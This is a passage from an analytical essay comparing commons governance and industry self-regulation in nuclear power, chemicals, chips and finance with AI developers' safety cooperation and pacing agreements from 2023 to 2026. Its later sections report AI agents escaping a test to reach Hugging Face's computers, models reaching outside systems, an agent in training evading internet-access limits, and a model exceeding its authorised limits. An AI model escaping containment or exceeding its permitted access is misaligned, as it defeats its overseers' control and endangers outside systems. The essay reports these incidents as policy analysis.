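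In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies that had evaluated Ostrom's design principles and found the principles well supported. They split the first principle into boundaries around users and boundaries around the resource, the second into fit with local conditions and balance between what users take and what they give, and the fourth into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource. Critics had objected, for example, that sharp boundaries don't suit herders who must move during a drought. Cox and colleagues concluded that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

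The last distinction is useful for AI because it is easy to confuse whether each developer has run the tests it promised with whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Knowing that developers ran the promised tests is of little use if those tests miss the danger.

Field evidence is limited because nobody assigned the principles to villages at random. Trust within a group may lead it both to write good rules and to look after its pastures. Comparisons help a little. Ostrom cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal in which farmers' crude channels of mud and sticks gave higher yields than modern concrete works run by national agencies. Better engineering would predict the opposite, though farmers and agencies may also have worked in different places.

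### How AI developers compare with the villages

Families in Törbel expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom lists heavy dependence on the resource and concern for the future among the conditions that help users organise. AI developers also depend on a shared resource, since a severe accident could damage public trust in all of them, but their investors can sell their shares rather than stay for the long term. A developer that hopes to win a decisive lead may expect to need its competitors' cooperation for only a few more years, so the threat of losing that cooperation later would do little to restrain it.

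Membership is also less stable. Törbel could refuse grazing rights to a newcomer, but existing developers can't stop a well-funded company from training a frontier model. Like the fishermen of Mawelle, who couldn't keep newcomers out either, each developer gets a smaller share of the rent as more competitors enter. A safety agreement among the current leaders might later have to admit new leaders on whatever terms they demand.

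In the villages, people could usually see others using the resource. Anyone could count the cows on a mountain. In many irrigation systems, the next farmer in line was already waiting by the channel and would notice if the previous one took too long, so monitoring took almost no extra effort. Developers do something similar when they try out a competitor's released model, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. But this doesn't reveal models that a company uses only internally, training runs in progress, or incidents it has kept to itself. Detecting those requires inspectors or staff who are willing to report, and both take much more effort than the monitoring in the villages did.

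The state of the resource is even harder to see. Ostrom's conditions also include reliable signs of that state and a shared understanding of how users' actions affect it. Farmers can see when grass is thin, but AI developers disagree about how dangerous their models are and which tests would show it, and a disaster may come without smaller warnings. Agreeing on a limit is difficult when some developers don't believe they are close to one.

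Developers look better placed to make their own rules. They know the technology, there are few of them, and their executives can talk to each other as the laboratory players did, within the limits of competition law. The principle about having a say is harder to satisfy, because an AI accident would hurt many people who had no part in making the developers' rules. In Törbel, the people who made the rules were also the ones who would suffer if the pasture failed.

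### Students, villagers and corporations

Laboratory experiments can show what a single rule does, because the experimenter can change that rule and hold the rest constant. They are good evidence that talk can change behaviour even when in theory it shouldn't, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't apply to executives. But the stakes in these experiments were small. Fehr and Gächter's players earned an average of $34 for about two hours. They also spent their own money and answered to nobody, so they were free to act on their anger, whereas a chief executive may have to justify to a board any large sum spent on principle.

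The students in the laboratory games paid to punish free riders and got nothing back. If AI developers could penalize each other, a developer might recover the cost of punishing a competitor by gaining its customers. Developers would then readily punish each other, but they would have a reason to accuse careful competitors as well as careless ones. A penalty system for rivals therefore needs an outside judge more than a village system does.

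When players in the fishery game agreed to use less, the experimenters counted this as a success because the group earned more. Companies that agree to produce less may also earn more, but their customers then pay higher prices. The ability to keep such promises helps a cartel as much as a safety agreement, and researchers studying the games or the villages can't distinguish the two without counting the effects on outsiders.

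Ostrom's closest case to an industry is probably the groundwater under Los Angeles County, where users included cities and water companies and pumping had become a race. Pasadena, the largest user of the Raymond Basin, sued the other users in 1937. The court had state engineers measure the basin, and by 1944 all but one of the parties had agreed to cut their pumping by the same proportion and have an official publicly report how much each had taken. So large organisations can agree to hold back, and the largest may take the lead, much as Olson would expect. But these users had a court backing their agreement, a meter on each well and an expert estimate of the safe limit. Most of them also served separate areas, so a city that pumped less didn't lose customers to its neighbour.

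## Safety cooperation in nuclear power, chemicals, chips and finance

Unlike most water users in the Raymond Basin, firms in the same industry usually compete with each other. Four American industries have nevertheless set up bodies to police their members or do research together. Nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants, chemical companies adopted a common code of conduct, chipmakers founded a joint laboratory, and stockbrokers pay for their own regulator. The four differ in how much their members compete and in what happens to a member that doesn't do its part, so comparing them gives some idea of which conditions matter for cooperation.

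### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research that found that shares in electric utilities generally lost value. It also notes that American regulators had approved no new nuclear plant since the accident.

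By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it. Its founding chairman explained, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees echoed the phrase in the title of the best-known account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

The utilities were also financially exposed to one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, when the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the industry created INPO because it belatedly noticed this exposure. That is probably too simple, because the levy was only $5 million per reactor in 1979 (it is now more than $150 million), and the utilities stood to lose far more if the public turned against nuclear power.

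INPO sends a team to each plant, usually about every two years. Some members are operators and engineers on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades the plant and keeps its report confidential, so staff can speak frankly without giving material to journalists or lawyers. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a poor grade had to sit among peers whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident.

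These meetings continue. At the November 2025 meeting, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, appeared on stage with INPO's Jeff Place (*Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Nuclear News, 2026).

Embarrassment is the mildest of INPO's penalties. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures plants against damage, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The insurer is a mutual, owned by its customers, so they share its losses and each has a direct interest in how the others run their reactors. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and federal rules require plants to carry this cover.

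The threat of losing insurance is a powerful selective incentive. Unlike withholding safety tests from a careless AI developer, withdrawing a reactor's insurance doesn't add to the danger, because the reactor then has to stop running.

INPO's last resort is to involve the government. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC closed in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

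The utilities control the board that oversees all this. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member companies, at least two of whom must have recent experience of supervising a plant. The board has a reason to be strict with its own members, because a lax inspection leaves the other directors exposed to the next accident. The NRC evidently trusts the arrangement to some degree, since the two organisations jointly prepared NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries.

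American reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the same years. Both changes suggest that plants were better run, and their timing is consistent with INPO having had a large effect on safety. But it is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

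Unlike AI developers, most utilities also had the advantage of being local monopolies with state-regulated prices during INPO's first two decades. A utility in Ohio could show engineers from Georgia how it maintained its pumps without losing customers. In Buchanan's terms, an extra member barely reduced the benefits to the others, so one club could serve the whole industry. Spending on safety also recovered part of its cost, because a reactor can't sell electricity while it is shut down.

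Later events suggest that competition needn't destroy such an arrangement. Around half of American reactors passed to independent companies that sold power at market prices, mostly from the late 1990s on. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety at these reactors improved after the change. But the new owners were selling a uniform product into a very large market. None of them could win that market by making better electricity, so they still had little to fear from letting another owner's engineers look around their plants.

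### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

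Nash, writing on the environmental codes of trade associations, observes that only industries with this kind of reputation have made their associations police their members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association did so in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. All of its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, had to adopt the programme to stay in the association.

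Responsible Care had ten principles, six codes and more than 100 management practices, but it did not specify what they should achieve. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. A company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and nobody from outside checked. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

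King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business. They judged a company to be doing well if its plants released less than expected. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members.

Members might have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. The effect of membership was then no longer statistically significant, though this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The evidence that members did no better than other companies seems fairly solid, but not the evidence that they did worse.

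The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. One possible explanation is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it, and so affected them more than its members.

Membership partly fit what Olson would predict. Large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals had the most to lose from a bad public image, and they joined more often. But companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox warn that such a programme can act as a smoke screen, because it makes careful and careless companies look alike and lets a careless company point to its membership after an accident.

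The companies seem to have kept it going because it protected their shared reputation, although its codes were about other things. Barnett and King tried to measure that reputation directly. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of other chemical companies departed from their expected values over five days. The sample covered 735 companies.

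After an accident, the company responsible lost about 1 percent of its value on average, and considerably more if an employee died. Other companies lost value too, and these losses were larger after Bhopal than before it, then smaller after the Responsible Care programme began. Fading memories of Bhopal may explain part of that decline, but accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry than fading memories alone would explain, which suggests that the programme had some effect.

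If members weren't getting cleaner any faster, something else must have protected them. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King suggest that an accident alarms people less when they already understand the plant and its risks, because they learn less from it. King and Lenox contrast the industry with fishing villages, where fishermen have to limit their catch, whereas a trade association can try to change what people think of the industry without fixing the underlying problem.

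*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a ten-year study of the industry, found that companies took part to keep up a programme that benefited the whole industry, rather than to gain something reserved for members. The public good they provided was public confidence, which unfortunately didn't depend much on whether the members deserved it.

A competitor's accident can bring a company customers as well as blame, but Barnett and King cite several cases in which the blame seems to have mattered more. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 competitors fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. Where losses spread like this, joint safety research should raise spending, as in the earlier example of safety that buyers can't see. AI may differ if customers can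 easily tell one developer from another.

In the 2000s, more than 15 years after Bhopal, the association behind Responsible Care began to require outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article in which King discusses the research, says that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. King adds that, according to a federal report, the study with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

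### Semiconductors

American chipmakers cooperated because they were losing to foreign competitors, not because there had been an accident. Japanese producers gained market share rapidly in the early 1980s, and in 1987 an advisory board to the Defense Department warned that the decline of American producers could threaten national security. Over the following year, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a joint research consortium. The government paid nearly half of its budget of about $200 million a year.

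According to Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, each member of Sematech paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5 percent. The smallest members would have carried a disproportionate share relative to sales, whereas in NATO's ordinary defence spending the largest member did. Many small chipmakers stayed out, saying they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year in Texas.

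SEMATECH's members shared mostly knowledge of how to make chips, such as how to etch thinner circuit lines and how to test new machines. SEMATECH didn't design chips, and its rules barred it from selling them. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, and several executives said these people were the best way to pass on knowledge. Members kept their product designs and most of their research to themselves. The six members in Irwin and Klenow's data alone spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, 11 times SEMATECH's whole budget.

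At first, SEMATECH's members also kept its results from outsiders. Companies that developed machines with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell them to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of its discoveries for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the one-year rule, and SEMATECH suspended it in 1991. Members could still claim new machines six to nine months before anyone else. This modest advantage may have been worth the dues because products age quickly in the chip industry.

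SEMATECH members that disliked the direction of its research could leave with two years' notice. Three did so in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing better processes to giving cash to equipment companies.

Irwin and Klenow compared 71 chip companies between 1970 and 1993 and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' own research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's total. Members may have spent less because they stopped duplicating each other's work. If ten companies would each have spent $5 million on testing the same machine, and a joint laboratory does it once, spending falls by $45 million and the companies learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow favoured this explanation and concluded that it gave no reason for a subsidy, since companies save money by sharing whether or not the government helps.

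Their evidence was weaker than it looked. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang rechecked the original data and found serious mistakes in the published results. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points in research spending relative to sales, should have been about 0.01. After they added more companies and five more years of data, the estimates remained very uncertain but on balance still pointed to a small reduction.

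Flamm and Wang also showed why sharing research needn't reduce spending on it, even in theory. In a version of their argument with invented numbers, two companies each need preliminary research that costs 9 before they can develop their own product for another 3, and each product would bring in 10. Alone, neither goes ahead, because it would spend 12 to earn 10. If they split the preliminary research, each pays 7.5 in total and both go ahead, so research spending rises from nothing to 15.

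The better evidence of SEMATECH's value to its members is that they contributed more after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before. They also let in foreign producers, which the original rules had excluded. It is less clear whether members of a safety consortium would keep paying, because a chipmaker could see the benefit of shared research in its own factory (Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million), while an AI developer may never know which accidents a shared test prevented.

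Total spending is a poor measure of success for AI developers that pool their safety research. Spending may fall because they have stopped repeating one another's work or because each now relies on the others to do the research. Telling these apart requires measuring how safe their models are.

### Finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, but unlike members of the others, they are legally required to join.

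FINRA's history starts with the stock market crash of 1929. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to police the markets, and in 1938 it allowed brokers to regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun that it kept behind the door and hoped never to use. The brokers' association registered with the SEC in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

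With few exceptions, a firm that wants to trade securities with the general public must be a member of FINRA, which writes rules for its members and inspects them. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary records for customers to look up. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, partly for giving customers misleading information.

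The SEC supervises FINRA: it must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, it inspects FINRA, and it hears members' appeals against penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, which shows how much expulsion, FINRA's harshest penalty, depends on the government.

Because membership is compulsory, researchers can't compare members with non-members, but they can study what happens to brokers who break the rules. Egan, Matvos and Seru used FINRA's public records to do this in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but many soon found work at another firm, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Public records and fines don't stop all misconduct,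 although there might well be more without them.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, also failed badly at least once. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of Nasdaq, an electronic stock market the association owned. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but the study found that they almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for not policing its members properly and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle claims from investors.

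The dealers knew each other, dealt with each other every day, kept to a common restraint and had a body that could punish those who broke its rules, all conditions that many hope for in AI. They used the restraint to raise prices, and the body ignored this. Suetens found a similar effect on a small scale, with pairs that had research contracts colluding more on price.

### Comparing the four

Four cases can't separate the causes. INPO had strong sanctions and weak rivalry, so either might explain why it did better than Responsible Care. FINRA is useful here because brokers compete hard and still submit to fines. They do so because the law leaves them no choice. None of the four shows close rivals imposing serious penalties on one another without the state's help. (Competition law is one reason, since it limits how far companies may punish a rival for breaking an industry agreement.)

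Each of these bodies was created in response to an accident or crisis. The nuclear industry acted within nine months, the chemical industry took almost five years to adopt its codes, and brokers formed their association ten years after the crash. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. Developers who waited for such an accident would probably have a strong motive to act afterwards, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that they would put some of their effort into advertising rather than safety.

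The four cases are reasonable evidence about inspections, reporting and joint research, but they provide almost no evidence about pacing, which is the hardest part of shared safety. INPO tells utilities how to run reactors, but doesn't ask any of them to build fewer or to build them later. Responsible Care didn't limit how many chemicals a company could sell, and SEMATECH existed to speed up its members. The closest thing to an agreed restraint on competition in any of the cases was the abusive one on Nasdaq.

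| | Nuclear power: INPO | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Chips: SEMATECH | Finance: FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984 | Market share lost to Japan | Crash of 1929 |
| Threat from the state | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | Moderate: fear of new regulation | Little: the state offered money | Strong: the SEC supervises FINRA |
| Sanctions | Grades shown to peers, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Gentle pressure only, with outside audits added later | None beyond loss of access | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
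| Rivalry among members | Weak | Strong in many products | Strong in products, weaker in manufacturing tools | Strong |
| Measured results | Much better operation, but no comparison group | No faster improvement than non-members, but less harm to others from accidents | Probably some saving on research, and members kept paying | Heavy penalties, but frequent repeat offences |
| What it suggests for AI developers | Inspection by peers can work if developers lose little by it and need something, such as insurance, that depends on the result | A code that nobody checks may restore trust without making models safer | Rivals may share tests and tools more readily than product research, especially if public money helps them start | Close rivals will accept real penalties if the law makes them join, but a public body has to watch the regulator |

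## What AI developers have shared and agreed, 2023 to 2026

Nuclear utilities, chemical companies and brokers organised after a disaster or a crash, but frontier AI developers started before one. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which they work on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. By July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer that was not a member, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

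A developer can meet some of its commitments under the Forum and the agreements that followed it with a few days of staff time, but it could lose its lead by meeting others.

### Money and knowledge

In October 2023 the Forum's members and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for safety research outside the companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* puts American developers' spending on data centres and other infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would be about 20,000 times the fund's initial size. By comparison, SEMATECH, the chipmakers' joint laboratory, charged its largest members up to $15 million each for a single year.

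Developers do most of their safety research in-house and publish some of it, so the fund is a poor measure of their total safety spending. It better reflects how much they will contribute to a shared fund, which is about as little as Olson would have expected.

Firms give up less by sharing information than by sharing money. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in safeguards, threats to models, and capabilities that could endanger the public. This exchange is the club good described earlier. Because it is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether members send many reports or almost none. Members still can't be sure why a competitor reports nothing.

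In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with harmful requests more often than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also gave more false answers.

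Each company learned something unflattering about its own models from a competitor. But the exercise was a pilot between two firms, and the models were already on sale, so neither had to reveal what it was working on. The two also remained wary of each other commercially. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its model Claude for breaking terms that forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, which suggests that rivals can keep safety work separate from commercial competition, at least when the models are already public.

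Developers have preferred to let the government test unreleased models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements that allow CAISI to evaluate models before release. A public tester can examine a model without showing it to competitors. In Buchanan's terms, this removes most of the loss that each member of a testing club imposes on the others.

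A discovery in late 2026 also went to the government first. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Such a finding is harder to class as a public good than an alignment method, which helps everyone when published. Publishing a way to break encryption would also help attackers, so secrecy protects people outside the two companies.

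The two companies had duplicated some work, which a private exchange might have prevented. But the duplication usefully showed that more than one laboratory could find such weaknesses and that others might follow.

### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models through distillation. This means training a new model on an existing model's answers, which often costs far less than building one from scratch. Developers use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but they object to competitors, especially in China, using it without permission. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of this in February, and OpenAI had told Congress that one of them, DeepSeek, was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work.

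The three companies had a clear financial reason to agree on this. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an unnamed source in the Hindustan Times article. If the loss were $3 billion, split equally among three companies, and sharing warnings prevented a tenth of it, each company would gain $100 million a year for little more than the time it takes to compile lists of suspicious accounts. In Olson's terms this is a privileged group, since any one of the three would probably fund the whole effort if it had to.

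Members also lose very little to each other by taking part. A list of suspicious accounts reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models, and sharing it harms only outsiders. Olson's trade associations asked for tariffs for much the same reason, and American chipmakers formed SEMATECH when Japanese producers were taking their customers. Firms in these cases cooperate to protect their rents, whereas most shared safety work requires them to give some up.

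The developers do have a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, such as those that stop it from helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. But most Chinese models are also cheaper, and anyone can download and run them, so the same warnings that keep dangerous models off the market may keep prices up. Safety and profit favor the same actions here, so this case is weak evidence of how developers behave when the two conflict.

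Even this sharing, from which the companies had much to gain, was limited because they weren't sure how much competition law allowed. They will presumably hesitate more to share information that brings them no profit.

### Project Glasswing as a club

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities, so that they can find and repair software weaknesses before attackers find them. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Both programmes check users' identities, monitor what they do and can withdraw access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

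Access to the model is a club good because Anthropic can exclude anyone, and one member's use takes little from the others except computing power. The repairs are closer to a public good. When a member fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs that software is safer, including Anthropic's competitors.

In Buchanan's clubs the members decide how many others to admit, but in Glasswing one company decides. The main danger of adding a member there is that someone might steal or misuse its access. Suppose the *n*th member finds new flaws worth 20/*n*, because later members mostly rediscover known flaws, and each member brings a 1 percent chance of a leak that would do damage of 200. The tenth member then adds 2 in value and 2 in expected damage, so the club should stop there. A company that earned fees from members and bore only half of the damage might continue to 20 members, even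 if it counted the full value of the repairs.

The larger weakness is that each developer sets its own criteria for trusting and suspending users. A user whom one company rejects can apply to another, so the least careful programme determines how hard it is for an attacker to get such a model. Developers could reduce this problem by telling each other whom they have suspended, as they already do with suspected copiers, though competition law may limit what they can share.

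In June 2026, after someone reported a way around Anthropic's safeguards, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The case illustrates the Ostroms' argument that excludability depends on the technology and institutions of the time, since a club has to be able to tell members from outsiders before it can exclude only the outsiders.

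### Restraint on pace

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

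The new rule resembles how the front-runner behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where its safety depends on its lead and is zero when it has no lead. How much the old pledge was worth depends on which model is right. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the second-placed firm changes nothing at first, while in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one lab's restraint reduces the risk considerably. In both, restraint by all the leading firms achieves far more than restraint by one.

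In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A UN scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. The incident was a common shock to AI developers, as Three Mile Island had been to nuclear utilities.

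The companies first responded separately. OpenAI (2026) said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had also reached other organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access.

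In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The Indian news agency ANI described three steps in the essay: independent evaluators inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. The computer scientists' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government for help with the tools that pacing would need.

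Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's steps, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else, and Business Today reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could matter a great deal, because they might one day let each company check that the others were keeping to a slower pace. But admitting them is the least demanding of the steps and doesn't itself slow any company down.

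Later that month, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Competitors would have trouble checking that promise because they can't see how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. Players in the laboratory games kept unenforced promises surprisingly often, but they at least learned the group's total after each round.

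Others rejected the idea. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the predictions irresponsible. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but he objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

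Huang's company sells chips to developers, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown. Gomez's company could be bound by rules that its larger competitors had written. These interests don't make either of them wrong. Olson would have expected Gomez's worry in particular, since firms that welcome others when sharing safety methods have good reason to be less welcoming when they share a market.

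In late September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company announced that it would pause training and testing its most capable models and using them with software tools. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meta had also delayed a model, citing safety and security.

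These pauses show that profit-seeking companies will sometimes stop, and OpenAI's probably cost it a good deal. But each company was responding to a problem with its own models, and another failure could bring it lawsuits and lost customers. A company in that position may pause for its own sake even if it expects its competitors to carry on. Competitors did carry on, with Google announcing its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. No company paused because the others had agreed to pause too.

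### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who then ran Google's AI work, proposed the most ambitious plan for shared standards. It called for a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, with funding from industry and backing from the US government. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

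At first, developers would voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for abilities in hacking, biology and deception. If the tests worked, they could become a legal condition for selling a frontier model in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the proposal within a day, and Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei agreed with the aim but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral points out that Hassabis wanted the rules to cover models from every country but did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs.

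A 30-day review is a small burden if developers can use the time for other preparations, but it may be a large one if it delays a release. As the racing models suggest, developers have much more reason to accept such a delay if it binds all of them than if it is voluntary. Hassabis hoped that prestige would help in the meantime, since being tested would mark a developer as one of the leaders. Such a mark is a selective incentive, though a weak one unless customers ask for it.

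By September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but it had lost its government backing. The fullest public account is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

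The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should run its own tests. CAISI already does some of this work, but part of the working group thought it had too few resources for the job.

Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The group hadn't yet approached some of the people on its list.

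Membership was still open. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the plan, while Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. The Authority could apply its standards to them later if their models reached a level that it would set. Some in the industry worry that three companies would be helping to decide which of their competitors must be tested and what counts as passing.

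Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised another doubt, telling reporters that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public concern. The planners had also not set out any enforcement powers. FINRA can fine brokers because the law makes them join and the SEC backs it. Without compulsory membership or a regulator's backing, the Authority might be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care in its early years.

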